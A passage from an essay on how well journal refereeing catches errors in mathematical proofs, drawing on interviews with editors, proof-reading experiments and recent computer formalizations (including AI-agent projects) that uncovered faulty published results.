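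Editors told Greiffenhagen that the main responsibility for correctness lies with the author. One put the author's share at 100 per cent and the referee's at 85, knowing that the total was more than 100. The principle makes sense, since nobody knows a paper better than its author, but each side can leave the checking to the other. Some interviewees had met young mathematicians who were unsure of a result and wanted a journal to accept it before they built on it. The editors found this unacceptable. If the paper then goes to a referee who leaves correctness to the author, nobody may check the doubtful step.

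Editors often have little room to intervene when a report is sketchy or comments only on the first half of the paper. By then the journal may have held the paper for months, and asking another referee would mean starting again. One editor said that in most such cases "I grudgingly publish the paper as is."

### Nathanson's charge

In 2008, the mathematician Melvyn Nathanson gave a harsher description in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*. "Many (I think most) papers in most refereed journals are not refereed", he wrote, in a passage that Geist and colleagues quote. In his account, someone reads the introduction and the statements of the results, glances at the proofs, and recommends publication if everything seems all right. He often found mistakes in journal articles, and he thought it did not matter whether he could correct them, because the literature was unreliable either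 way.

Several of Greiffenhagen's interviewees said similar things about less prestigious journals, and one called refereeing there almost non-existent. Others disagreed. One thought the choice of referee mattered more than the level of the journal, and another said that lower-level journals often ask people who get fewer requests and so have more time. Almost every report Greiffenhagen collected ends with a list of small corrections, sometimes several pages long, which shows that some referees read closely. But his interviewees chose which reports to share, and they may have kept back the poor ones.

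Nathanson's claim about "most" remains untested. Greiffenhagen counted how often the editors mentioned journals at each of the four levels of an Australian ranking, and 78 of the 105 mentions were of journals in the top two levels. The questionnaire by Geist and colleagues reached five editors of lower-level journals, whose estimates of how many referees check well varied too much to give a meaningful average.

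Even editors who shared some of Nathanson's doubts wanted to keep refereeing. Almost all of them trusted published papers more than preprints, and some would not publish a paper that relied on an unpublished result. Greiffenhagen notes in his paper on quick opinions that mathematicians were among the first to adopt preprint servers. Most learn about new results there, but they have not given up refereeing. Editors said that refereeing often improves the presentation and ensures that at least one person reads the paper. One editor said it "adds a bit of certainty". That description fits the earlier example well, in which an imagined mixture of careful and careless referees lowers the share of faulty papers from a third to a fifth.

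The editors were less convincing on how rare serious mistakes are. They said that referees hardly ever find a mistake that destroys a result, and that few such mistakes turn up in published papers. Both could be true if authors seldom submit papers with serious errors. Greiffenhagen adds that mathematicians tell each other stories about serious errors in leading journals, which suggests that such errors are unusual. But they can only tell these stories about errors that someone has found, and Bergman, reading closely, found false theorems more often than the editors' remarks would suggest.

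Many editors also described a system "under stress", with too many papers and not enough referees. A few thought it was collapsing, but more thought it had not yet reached a crisis. Greiffenhagen conducted these interviews before AI systems could write plausible research papers. If submissions increase, whether people or machines write them, journals will have to find more referees or accept quicker checks.

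### Correction through use

The usual reply to Nathanson is that if a result is important, other mathematicians will apply it, generalise it or prove it in another way, and one of them will notice if it is false. Most of Greiffenhagen's interviewees believed this. In their experience, people usually find mistakes when they try to use a result, and the person who finds the mistake is often the author. While reading the galley proofs of his own paper for *Inventiones Mathematicae*, one interviewee found a serious mistake that the referee had missed. He withdrew the paper, and two years later somebody else proved the result.

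The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each of seven famous problems, but it awards the prize only if at least two years have passed since the solution was published and mathematicians have generally accepted it. For a result of that importance, the delay gives many experts time to study the proof.

Most theorems never get this attention, and even wide use can leave an error undetected. Applying a theorem tests its statement only in the cases where people apply it, and does not test its proof. People used Roos's theorem and the false lemma in Voevodsky's 1993 paper for years before anyone found the errors.

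Users of a theorem may not look for errors in its proof either. In the survey by Mejia-Ramos and Weber, mathematicians said that they commonly read published proofs for insight rather than to check them, and that they consider the reputations of the author and the journal. According to Dreher and Heinze, 72 per cent agreed that it was not uncommon for them to believe a proof because an academic journal had published it. The defence is therefore partly circular, because referees can pass a plausible step on the grounds that later users will test the result, when those users accept it because a referee has passed it.

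Experienced mathematicians seem less inclined to trust journals. Dreher and Heinze surveyed 243 researchers who had attended workshops at Oberwolfach, a prestigious research institute in Germany, and asked when they accept a theorem as valid in their own work. On average, they agreed most with checking the proof step by step and least with relying on a refereed journal. Full professors relied on journals less than postdocs did. Participants who had refereed at least three papers relied on journals about one standard deviation less than those who had never refereed, but there were only seven people in the second group. A minority rejected every criterion except checking the proof step by step. Dreher and Heinze caution that participants may have given the answers they thought respectable.

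The more people use a theorem, the more likely someone is to notice an error in it. If each user of a false theorem has a 5 per cent chance of noticing the error, independently of the others, the chance that somebody notices is 92 per cent with 50 users and only about 10 per cent with two. But if all 50 apply the theorem in the same cases, and the error doesn't affect those cases, the last 49 add little to the chance of catching it.

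Greiffenhagen quotes an interviewee whose colleagues argue that if a result is not interesting, nobody will read it, so it does not matter whether it is correct. But correctness does matter once someone needs the result. One senior mathematician recalled a doctoral student who was finishing a thesis and presented its main result at the blackboard. The supervisor saw that it could not be true. The student had checked every computation but had relied on a published paper that contained a mistake.

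Someone close to the subject might have warned the student, because specialists often know about doubts that never appear in print. One editor asked several experts for quick opinions on a paper and received no replies. The editor later learned at a party that they hadn't replied because people in the field doubted the result but had not found a mistake. A student or a mathematician from another field who finds such a paper in a journal has no way of knowing about these doubts.

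When few people use a theorem, the referee may be the only person who checks it for decades. If the editors who said refereeing is thin at lower-level journals are right, many of these theorems also got the least careful refereeing.

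## Experiments on how mathematicians judge proofs

Referees cannot say how many errors they miss, but an experimenter can show mathematicians an argument with a known error and see who notices it. Most of the experiments below used arguments only a few lines long. Two experiments had five arguments in common, so we can compare the verdicts of different groups.

### Eight mathematicians thinking aloud

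For *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?* (2008), Weber interviewed eight research mathematicians at a regional university in the southern United States. All had refereed for journals, and none specialised in number theory, the subject of the eight arguments he gave them. He introduced four as the work of students on a first course in proofs. Each was meant to prove that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n. He introduced the other four as papers that a mathematician might submit to an expository journal. Three of these were sound, and Weber had written the fourth to contain an error. The mathematicians thought aloud while they read. They had 45 minutes for the second, harder set, and only two finished it.

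Weber's flawed argument claims to prove that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4:

1. Suppose there are only finitely many such primes. Multiply them all together and add 4 to get a number a.
2. Dividing a by 4 leaves remainder 1.
3. Any number with remainder 1 must have at least one prime factor with remainder 1.
4. None of the primes in the list divides a, because it would then have to divide 4 as well.
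5. This is a contradiction.

The theorem is true, but step 3 is false. The number 9 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, but its only prime factor, 3, leaves remainder 3. All eight mathematicians rejected the argument. The error was fairly easy to catch, since anyone who tests step 3 on 5, 9 and 13 will see it fail at 9.

Weber also looked at how the mathematicians dealt with single steps. On 225 occasions, a mathematician read an assertion that they could reasonably have checked. They accepted 122 of these at once without comment, rejected 20 and could not decide about six. In the remaining 77 cases, they hesitated and then accepted the assertion for a reason they gave aloud. They worked out something close to a proof in only 15 of the 77, gave an informal reason in 33 and relied on examples alone in 19. The other ten fitted no category.

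To check whether a perfect square can leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, one participant tried the squares of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 24, found only remainders of 0 and 1, and moved on. Another accepted that 3ᵃ + 1 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 8 for every even number a after working out that 3² + 1 is 10. Both conclusions are true, but a false one that holds for small numbers would have passed the same tests. Weber suggests that the mathematicians either saw how to turn their examples into a proof or were content with a high degree of confidence, but he could not tell which because he had not asked how certain they were.

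### Where readers look

Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, recorded readers' eye movements because speaking aloud may change how people read, and people cannot report what they do unconsciously. They tested 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year mathematics students at Loughborough University in England. Each participant judged six arguments alone, with no time limit, on a screen with a hidden infrared camera. Five arguments came from Weber's study and the sixth was from calculus. The table shows how many people judged each argument valid.

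| Argument | Weber: 8 mathematicians | Inglis and Alcock: 12 mathematicians | Inglis and Alcock: 18 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 divides n, by odd and even cases (clear mistakes) | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 3 divides n, by contradiction | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| 3 divides n, with a step unexplained | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 divides n, assuming the conclusion (clear mistake) | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Integral of 1/x | not used | 6 | 11 |
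| Primes with remainder 1 (clear mistake) | 0 | 0 | 8 |

None of the 20 mathematicians accepted an argument with a clear mistake, while about half of the students did. But six of the 20 rejected the argument by contradiction, which the researchers who first used it had considered sound. On these short arguments, the mathematicians were more likely to be too strict than too lenient.

The students and mathematicians took about the same time overall, but the students spent 55 per cent of it looking at formulae, compared with 45 per cent for the mathematicians, who spent more of theirs on the words connecting the formulae. The mathematicians also moved their eyes from one line to another more often, about 79 times per proof compared with about 53 for the students. Most of the extra movements were between neighbouring lines.

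Inglis and Alcock suspected that the mathematicians were looking for warrants, the often unstated reasons why one line follows from another. They tested this on the argument about primes by counting how often a reader looked from a line to the one before it and back again. The mathematicians did this more often where the new line needed a reason than where it merely introduced a definition, which would not be expected if they were only more restless than the students. The difference averaged 14.9 such movements for mathematicians and 5.0 for students. The counts don't measure whether readers found the right reason, and someone who looks back and forth many times may still accept a false step.

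### Do mathematicians skim a proof first?

Some of Weber's participants said they first read a proof quickly for the big picture and then return to the details. Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011) call reading for the overall structure "zooming out" and filling in the steps between lines "zooming in". In Weber's transcripts, seven of the eight participants began by working out what kind of argument the proof used. One looked ahead to check that a proof that started with odd numbers also covered even ones. But identifying the kind of argument does not always require reading ahead, because a reader can often recognise a proof by contradiction from its first line. Weber told Inglis and Alcock that he had no recording of anyone reading a whole proof through quickly before checking it.

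Inglis and Alcock reasoned that people who skim a proof first must see its last line early. On average, the mathematicians first looked at the last line after 50 per cent of their total reading time, and the students after 66 per cent. The figures were almost the same for the argument by contradiction, which has two cases and so more structure to survey. Inglis and Alcock concluded that neither group skimmed first. After the experiment, one mathematician told them that she normally scans a proof before reading it line by line, but this did not match her recorded eye movements.

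Weber and Mejia-Ramos replied in *On mathematicians' proof skimming* (2013), which reanalysed the same data and concluded that mathematicians had frequently skimmed first. An average of 50 per cent does not rule this out. If readers reached the last line after 20 per cent of their time in half of the readings and after 80 per cent in the other half, the average would be 50 per cent even though half of the readings began with a skim. Inglis and Alcock published a response. The ten mathematicians in their later study did not skim first.

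The data are good evidence that mathematicians don't always skim a proof first, though some may sometimes do so. Inglis and Alcock acknowledge that the arguments they used may have been too simple to need an overview. A referee has much more reason to skim a 70-page paper than a five-line proof, where skimming saves almost no effort.

### Missed errors or different standards?

The mathematicians in the eye-movement study split evenly, six against six, over the calculus argument. It claims to prove that the integral of 1/x is ln x plus a constant. The usual formula for integrating a power of x fails for 1/x, which is x to the power −1, because it would mean dividing by zero. The argument approaches that case through powers close to −1:

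1. For any k other than −1, ∫ xᵏ dx = xᵏ⁺¹/(k + 1) + c.
2. Changing the constant gives ∫ xᵏ dx = (xᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(k + 1) + c′.
3. Call the fraction y and let n = 1/(k + 1). Rearranging gives x = (1 + y/n)ⁿ.
4. As n grows without limit, (1 + y/n)ⁿ tends to eʸ, "by properties of e".
5. Meanwhile k tends to −1. So x tends to eʸ, and y tends to ln x.
6. So ∫ xᵏ dx tends to ln x + c′ as k tends to −1, and therefore ∫ x⁻¹ dx = ln x + c′.

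The arithmetic supports the conclusion. For x = 2, the fraction in step 2 falls from 0.6956 when k is −0.99 to 0.6934 when k is −0.999, approaching ln 2 (about 0.6931). Plus' *Intriguing integrals part II* presents a similar argument and credits Leonhard Euler with the formula behind step 4.

A strict reader can still object to two of the steps. Euler's formula concerns a fixed y, but here x is fixed and y changes as n grows, so step 4 needs more justification than "properties of e". Step 6 assumes that the limit of the integrals is the integral of the limit, which is not always true. For example, suppose a spike of area 1 just to the right of zero keeps getting taller and narrower. The height at every point eventually drops to zero and stays there, but the area remains 1. This does not happen with powers of x over a range of positive numbers, so step 6 could be justified in a few lines.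 The question is whether the proof is valid without them.

The mathematicians who explained their doubts to Inglis and Alcock mentioned other omissions. One could not tell how the author defined eʸ and the logarithm, but suspected that the argument worked anyway. Another called it "probably valid" but worried about the assumptions "hidden under the hood".

People might disagree over such an argument because some of them missed a problem that others saw, or because they all saw the same omission but differed over whether it matters. If the first explanation is right, pointing out the problem should change the minds of those who missed it.

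In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians to judge a purported proof in undergraduate calculus. The participants disagreed substantially. The researchers then showed those who had accepted the argument a reason that other mathematicians had given for rejecting it, and most did not change their verdict. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument. Inglis and colleagues concluded that mathematicians do not share a single standard of validity.

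This is better evidence for different standards than for missed errors, but it does not rule out missed errors. People may stick to a verdict because they have already committed to it. Those who rejected the argument were also more confident than those who accepted it, which would make sense if some of them had found a definite fault, while those who accepted it had only failed to find one.

A clearer case is a student argument in Weber's study that goes straight from "n × n is a multiple of 3" to "3 divides n". This step follows from the standard theorem that a prime which divides a product must divide one of the factors. All eight mathematicians noticed that the argument needed this theorem, but five judged the argument invalid, two judged it valid and one would not decide. They did not know whether the student's class had already proved the theorem, and some thought the exercise would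 be pointless if it had.

These disagreements seem to be limited to borderline cases. In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) asked 94 mathematicians whether each of five arguments was a proof. The mathematicians disagreed about two of them, one that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) report that 62 per cent accepted one of these two and 39 per cent the other, while agreement on the remaining three was above 98 per cent. Mathematicians who agree that an argument is a proof may still disagree about how good a proof it is. In Inglis and Aberdein's *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, mathematicians who assessed a single proof disagreed widely about its qualities, including how precise it was.

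Two referees may both notice a gap but disagree about it because one considers the missing step routine and the other wants the author to write it out. Anyone counting missed errors has to separate these disagreements from real oversights.

### How much the author's name counts

Six of the eight mathematicians Weber interviewed said they would check a mathematician's proof differently from a student's. Four said they would be quicker to assume a doubtful assertion was wrong if a student had written it, and that they would work harder to see why it might be right in a colleague's proof.

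*The effect of authority on the persuasiveness of mathematical arguments* (Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, 2009) describes three experiments in which students and research mathematicians judged how persuasive various arguments were. Some participants saw an argument with an eminent mathematician's name, and others saw it without a name. One argument, by the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, supports the claim that the decimal expansion of π contains a million sevens in a row. Nobody has proved this, but the digits of π look random, and an endless random sequence would almost certainly contain such a run. In some of the experiments, both students and mathematicians found an argument more persuasive when it carried the expert's name. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos concluded that the name makes a difference only when readers are already unsure about the argument.

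When nobody can check an argument completely, it is reasonable to give some weight to its source. A proof is different because a reader could in principle check it without knowing who wrote it. But referees who cannot follow a step in the time they have are also unsure, and the experiments suggest that a famous name helps persuade readers who are unsure.

*The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* describes interviews in which nine mathematicians evaluated six arguments. Their evaluations of the same argument changed depending on whether the researchers attributed it to a mathematician or to a student. This need not reflect a bias about what is true, since a marker may want to see whether a student knows why a step holds but may not need a colleague to show this. In refereeing, though, it means that established authors have to justify fewer of their steps.

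### Planting errors in papers

An experimenter could directly measure how many errors referees catch by planting errors in research papers known to be correct and sending the papers out for review. A good test would put some errors in difficult parts and others in routine passages, and include both repairable errors and errors that make the theorem false. Some referees should get the original paper, to show how often they object to sound steps. The experimenter would also have to ask referees about errors they corrected in their heads and thought too small to report.

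None of the mathematical experiments described here did this. The closest was Weber's argument about primes, which all 20 mathematicians in the two studies rejected. Even when all 20 people catch an error, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as about 14 per cent. A proper trial would also take many hours of expert work. If 60 referees read the same paper and 70 per cent of them caught a given error, the margin of uncertainty would be about 12 percentage points either way. At nine hours per referee, the trial would take 540 hours for one paper of ordinary length.

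Medical journals have tested whether reviewers notice weaknesses deliberately added to a paper. For *Effect on the quality of peer review of blinding reviewers and asking them to sign their reports* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight weaknesses to a paper that the *British Medical Journal* was about to publish and sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 returned a report. On average, these reviewers commented on two of the eight weaknesses. Hiding the authors' names or asking the reviewers to sign their reports made no significant difference.

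*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (Schroter et al., 2008) reports an experiment with 607 reviewers for one journal. The researchers planted nine major errors in each of three papers and trained some of the reviewers. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between 29 and 33 per cent. Training had only a small effect.

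We cannot assume that mathematical referees would do equally badly. Most of the planted errors concerned how a study was designed, analysed or reported, and a reviewer may notice such a weakness without thinking it worth mentioning. Reviewers who have found two good reasons to reject a paper may also stop looking for more. A medical reviewer normally cannot see whether the authors collected their data properly, while a proof is supposed to contain everything the reader needs to check it.

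Other differences make the mathematical referee's task harder. A reviewer with an independent 29 per cent chance of catching each of nine errors has about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one, which may be enough to stop a bad paper. But a proof may have only one fatal error, which a referee with the same ability would miss 71 per cent of the time. Natural errors may also be harder to find than planted ones, because they have already escaped the author, who probably knows the argument better than anyone else.

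### From nine lines to a hundred pages

Some of the findings about short arguments probably apply to long papers too. Mathematicians who accept steps in a nine-line proof after trying a few examples are unlikely to be stricter when they have thousands of steps to check. If mathematicians disagree about how much detail an elementary calculus argument needs, they probably also disagree about research papers, where it is less clear what every reader should know.

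The perfect scores on clear mistakes are much less likely to carry over to refereeing. The mathematicians in the eye-movement study spent roughly 13 minutes on six arguments totaling about 40 lines, or nearly 20 seconds per line. A referee who spends six minutes per page, as in the earlier example of a 100-page paper, has nine seconds per line on a 40-line page, and the mathematics is far harder. The participants also knew that their only task was to decide whether each argument was valid. A referee must also judge a paper's importance and presentation, and usually expects the main result to be right.

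Long papers can also contain kinds of errors that short arguments cannot. An author may define a term on page 10 and use it in a slightly different sense on page 80, or apply an early lemma to a case that the lemma excludes. Each page may look correct on its own, so the referee has to remember the exact wording of the earlier page when reading the later one. An experiment that shows people one screen of text at a time cannot measure how often referees catch these errors.

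## What turned up when published proofs were re-checked by computer

Formalizing a published proof means rechecking work that referees have usually already accepted. A referee may accept a step because it looks plausible, but whoever writes the formal version has to work through every step, including the dull ones.

If a proof assistant's kernel rejects a step, the paper may still be right. The formalizer may have mistranslated a definition, or the assistant's library may lack a standard fact. Someone has to find the cause and, if the paper is wrong, decide whether the error is worth reporting.

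### Two proofs that needed repair

In *Mathematics and the Formal Turn*, Avigad (2023) credits the formalization of the Kepler conjecture's proof with "one major correction", which was to the incomplete argument that Hales and his colleagues found in the printed proof. Avigad also quotes the team's remark that it corrected "hundreds of small errors" along the way. The original manuscript had about 250 pages, so that is roughly one error per page or more. But the team worked largely from a reorganised proof that Hales had written for the formalization, and some of the errors may have been in passages the twelve referees never saw.

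The next case is an ordinary research paper. In 2013, Vladimir Shchur published a theorem about Gromov-hyperbolic spaces, in which every triangle is thin, meaning that each side stays close to the other two. The theorem concerns inefficient routes, such as a route whose length between any two of its points is at most twice the shortest distance. In the ordinary plane, such a route can stray arbitrarily far from the straight line between its ends. For example, two sides of an equilateral triangle form such a route, and if the sides are 1,000 km long, the corner is 866 km from the third side. By the Morse lemma, an inefficient route in a hyperbolic space stays within a fixed distance of the shortest one, however far apart the ends are. Shchur's theorem bounds that distance, and the bound is the best possible up to a constant factor.

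When Sébastien Gouëzel tried to formalize a theorem that gives a sharper bound in the Morse lemma, he found an error in its proof. He and Shchur made a repair that Avigad calls "nontrivial", and the theorem still stands. Most people who use the Morse lemma only need to know that some bound exists, which mathematicians had proved long before in other ways, so their work would not have exposed the error.

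### Roby's lemma

Norbert Roby's paper had more depending on it. It deals with divided powers, which are a way of keeping some of the methods of calculus where division is impossible. Many formulas in calculus contain the expression xⁿ/n!, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Number theorists often work modulo a prime p, which means that they keep only remainders after division by p. Since p! is a multiple of p, it counts as zero, and nobody can divide by it. Algebraists therefore introduce new objects γₙ(x) that obey the rules xⁿ/n! would obey if the division made sense. One of the rules is

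> γₘ(x) · γₙ(x) = ((m + n)! / (m! n!)) · γₘ₊ₙ(x)

The fraction on the right is always a whole number, so the rule makes sense even modulo p. For m = n = 1, the rule gives γ₁(x) · γ₁(x) = 2γ₂(x), just as x · x is twice x²/2. Crystalline cohomology, a theory that attaches algebraic invariants to equations modulo p, relies on these objects.

In 2024, Antoine Chambert-Loir of Paris went back to Roby's paper as part of an effort to translate mathematical literature into a form computers can check. Lidovky.cz's *Matematici měli 59 let chybu v důležitém důkazu. Naštěstí se dala opravit* reports that he noticed Roby had left out a symbol when copying an expression, and that this invalidated the whole proof. Bernstein identifies the faulty result as Lemma 8 and quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's comment that it "seems to be false".

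Roby's slip was worse than a misprint because later steps in the argument used the shortened expression. To catch it, a reader who checked each line only against the one before would have had to compare the two expressions symbol by symbol at the point where the shortening occurred.

Lidovky.cz reports that a more recent proof holds and that the work based on Roby's result, including crystalline cohomology, should still be correct. But the first alternative a specialist looked up might not have settled the matter, since Bernstein also mentions errors in the appendix on the same topic in Pierre Berthelot and Arthur Ogus's 1978 book.

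Sources disagree about how long the error lasted. Lidovky.cz counts the 59 years in its headline from 1965, when it says Roby's paper appeared, while Bernstein dates the paper to 1976. The earlier date is more likely, because Roby's standard paper on the subject, "Les algèbres à puissances divisées", appeared in 1965.

### A faulty step in particle physics

The clearest mistake comes from physics and takes only school algebra to follow. In the Standard Model of particle physics, one Higgs field gives other particles their mass. The two-Higgs-doublet model adds a second. Its potential is a formula that assigns an energy to every pair of values the fields can take, and the model makes physical sense only if the potential is stable, meaning the energy has a lower limit. In 2006, Markos Maniatis and three colleagues published a widely cited theorem on when the potential is stable. Joseph Tooby-Smith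 of the University of Bath tried to formalize it in Lean and found that a condition they called sufficient does not guarantee stability (Newsbomb, *Για πρώτη φορά, υπολογιστής εντοπίζει σφάλμα σε σημαντική μελέτη φυσικής*).

The condition tests the potential in one direction at a time. A direction fixes the ratios between the field values while their overall size grows. The potential contains fourth-power and second-power terms in the fields. If the sum of the fourth-power terms is positive in a given direction, they eventually outweigh the second-power terms and the energy rises. If the fourth-power terms cancel out, the sum of the second-power terms must not be negative. The 2006 paper treats a potential that passes this test in every direction as stable.

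A simplified potential with one number for each field, a and b, is enough to show what goes wrong:

> V = b⁴ − ab

In any direction where b is not zero, the term b⁴ is positive and eventually outweighs the other term. Where b is zero, both terms are zero, so the potential V stays at zero. V therefore passes the test in every direction. But if we hold b at 1 and let a grow, V is 1 − a, which falls without limit.

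Each direction has a lowest energy, but the lowest energies themselves have no limit:

| Direction | Potential in that direction | Lowest energy |
|---|---|---|
| a = 10b | b⁴ − 10b² | −25 |
| a = 100b | b⁴ − 100b² | −2,500 |
| a = 1,000b | b⁴ − 1,000b² | −250,000 |

The faulty step is to infer, from the energy having a lower bound in every direction, that a single lower bound holds for all directions. In prose, a reader can easily mistake the first statement for the second. In Lean, proving that the potential is stable requires giving a single number and showing that the energy never falls below it, and here no such number exists.

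The theorem is false as published, but the test goes wrong only if the fourth-power terms vanish in some direction. If they are positive in every direction, they have a smallest positive value, and a single lower bound is enough. This may be why Tooby-Smith thinks the error has a dramatic effect on the paper itself but is unlikely to cause problems in later papers that cite it. According to Focus' *Научные исследования по физике содержат ошибки*, the original authors agreed with him and said that a correction would appear.

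Focus also reports that this was the first physics paper Tooby-Smith had checked in this way. He fears that many others contain similar errors, because physicists care less than mathematicians about fine details. One paper is weak evidence for this. If one physics paper in 20 had a comparable error, he would have had a 5 per cent chance of finding one at the first attempt, and newspapers would hardly have reported the check if he had found nothing.

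### Proofs that held up

In 2020, Peter Scholze asked for a computer check of one of his own proofs, writing that he still had "some small lingering doubts". He later recalled "almost getting crazy" over it. The proof concerned liquid vector spaces, which he and Dustin Clausen had introduced to make algebraic methods work better in analysis. A team led by Johan Commelin formalized the proof in Lean, verifying the part that worried Scholze by June 2021 and finishing the rest in July 2022. The slides *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* report that the proof needed "only minor corrections".

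The project to formalize the liquid tensor theorem improved its proof. The original used an object that Scholze knew to exist but could not write down, and its existence depended on results from a distant part of topology. Commelin realized that a simple, explicit object was enough for every intended application. Scholze said that six months earlier he had not understood why his argument worked, and that he came to see why during the formalization. The project is a weak test of refereeing, however, because the team checked a version from lecture notes.

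Thomas Bloom's theorem of 2022 states that any set of whole numbers with positive density contains a finite subset whose reciprocals add up to 1, as in 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6. Bloom and Bhavik Mehta verified the proof in Lean within a few months, while the journal was still reviewing the paper. Timothy Gowers thought it might be the first serious result in mainstream mathematics that a referee did not have to check.

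The most famous proof to pass such a check is the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude had formalized a complete proof in Lean through autoformalization, in which an AI system does most of the formalizing. Dozens of copies of Claude worked for 11 days, with occasional high-level instructions from one researcher, and produced 13 million lines of code and 29,500 intermediate theorems. They organized the work on Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a tree of statements and the proofs linking them. DAPLab (2026) gives the same figures, but it is not an independent check because two of Prove2Me's builders work at DAPLab, a Columbia University laboratory. The formal proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms, and a separate program confirmed that the theorem's statement matches the one in Mathlib, the main community library for Lean.

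Anthropic does not mention any error in the published proof, but Claude worked from a simplified version by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor, not the text that Wiles's referees had approved. If the 129 pages printed in 1995 contain a mistake that the later version avoids, this project would not have found it.

Buzzard leads a community project, begun in 2024, to formalize the same theorem, and he expected it to take years. He called Claude's proof an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement". He thought it showed that AI-written formal proofs are now robust enough for others to build on, because it has many layers, each using the ones below. He did not say that it had made the theorem more certain or turned up any mistakes. He said that tools based on these techniques would later help with "rooting out errors" in the existing literature. Few number theorists doubted the theorem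 by 2026, so a successful check could not change many minds. It mainly gave mathematicians a large body of checked material and evidence that machines can now formalize proofs of this size.

### More than 30 false claims about finite simple groups

In October 2026, the start-up Axiom Math announced that its AI agents had formalized the whole classification of finite simple groups in Lean. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), dozens of agents, directed by engineers and mathematicians, produced about 43.1 million lines of code in 24 days. This project followed the original papers much more closely than the Fermat project had. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues describe it in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* as a formalization of the "first-generation proof", which is spread over hundreds of journal articles.

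Most of the faults the agents found were minor, such as typographical errors, wrong table entries and missing hypotheses. Axiom lists 34 "noteworthy deviations from the published record" that it had to resolve. In a list of faulty proofs, Bernstein describes the outcome as counterexamples to more than 30 published claims, which probably largely overlap with Axiom's 34.

A claim can have a counterexample and need only a minor correction. "Every prime number is odd" is false because of 2, but "every prime number greater than 2 is odd" is true. An author who forgets such a condition may still apply the claim only where it holds, so the number of false claims is a poor guide to how many arguments fail.

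The most substantial problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Much of the classification relies on involutions, the elements of a group that, like reflections, undo themselves when applied twice. Group theorists try to identify an unknown simple group from the centralizers of its involutions. The centralizer of an element is the set of all elements that commute with it. Sometimes a centralizer contains a piece of odd size that hides the structure they are looking for. The Unbalanced Group Theorem lists, roughly, the simple groups in which this can happen, so that the rest of the proof can deal with them separately.

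The fault was in John Walter's 1986 proof. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a report on a Chinese business site, says that a closure claim in the proof was false. A class of objects is closed under an operation if applying the operation to members of the class always gives another member. Even numbers are closed under addition, but prime numbers are not, since 3 + 5 = 8. An argument that moves from one group to another needs such a claim, because otherwise it may reach a group that its earlier results do not cover. The counterexample to Walter's claim is PSL₂(49), a group with 58,800 elements that comes from two-by-two matrices over a number system of 49 elements.

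The repair required a new theorem because adding a forgotten condition would not have been enough. Huxiu reports that Axiom worked with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two of the mathematicians writing the second-generation proof, and used a theory that Solomon had published in 1976. They called the new theorem "Preservation of simple tops". Cureton and colleagues say that their formal proof avoids the faulty argument by taking a different route. The Unbalanced Group Theorem and the classification are still true. Walter's faulty argument had remained for 40 years in one of the most closely studied proofs in mathematics. It was a separate problem from the quasithin case, which Aschbacher and Smith had settled in 2004.

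By Axiom's account, only one of the 34 deviations was serious enough to need new mathematics. The others range from less substantial faults in arguments to statements that were false as printed but easy to correct. Axiom decided which deviations were noteworthy, and it has a commercial interest in showing that computer checks find things people miss. It says it will publish the full list of errata after consulting group theorists, who can then judge the deviations for themselves.

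The error rate implied by the 34 deviations depends on how many works we divide by. If each deviation was in a different work, the rate would be about 7 per cent of the more than 500 articles that Axiom counts in the original proof. Cureton and colleagues' project page gives a total of 715 papers and books, which would lower the rate to 5 per cent, but also describes a collection of 139 source works, which would raise it to 24 per cent. Bergman's 13 per cent for false theorems falls within this range, but only because the range is so wide.

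### The Stacks Project and a set of economics papers

In November 2026, Axiom announced another large formalization, of the Stacks Project, an online reference work on algebraic geometry and related fields. Johan de Jong of Columbia University started the project in 2005, and many mathematicians have contributed to it since. The journalist Aditya Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that Axiom's agents turned the project's roughly 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of Lean.

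Mehta's article gives no count of errors in the original text. The company's comments in it are about building a foundation for later work, and its chief executive, Carina Hong, says the hard part was keeping so many connected definitions consistent. We would learn little about journal referees even from a full count, because the Stacks Project is an online reference work that its contributors keep revising, and they may have already fixed an error reported ten years ago.

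A smaller project is more informative about ordinary papers. *EconCSLib* (2026) describes an AI-assisted formalization of published research on the border between economics and computer science. It reports no "fatal" mistakes so far, but several minor bugs, some unstated assumptions, and true theorems with incorrect proofs that needed replacing. Bergman's reviews show a similar pattern.

In those economics papers, the AI agent found the new proofs itself, which is convenient but can hide errors in the published ones. A person who spends three weeks stuck on a false lemma will remember it and probably write to the author, while an agent given the same lemma may prove a slightly different one in an hour and move on. Unless the agent is instructed to record every departure from the source, the finished code may show only that the theorem is true.

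### Why these projects do not give an error rate

The projects checked quite different kinds of text:

| Work | What the formalizers followed | Most serious fault reported | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture | Mostly a proof rewritten for formalization | Incomplete argument | Repaired |
| Shchur's theorem | Published paper | Error in the proof | Repaired |
| Roby's lemma | Published paper | Apparently false lemma | A later proof replaces it |
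| Two-Higgs-doublet model | Published paper | False theorem | Correction promised |
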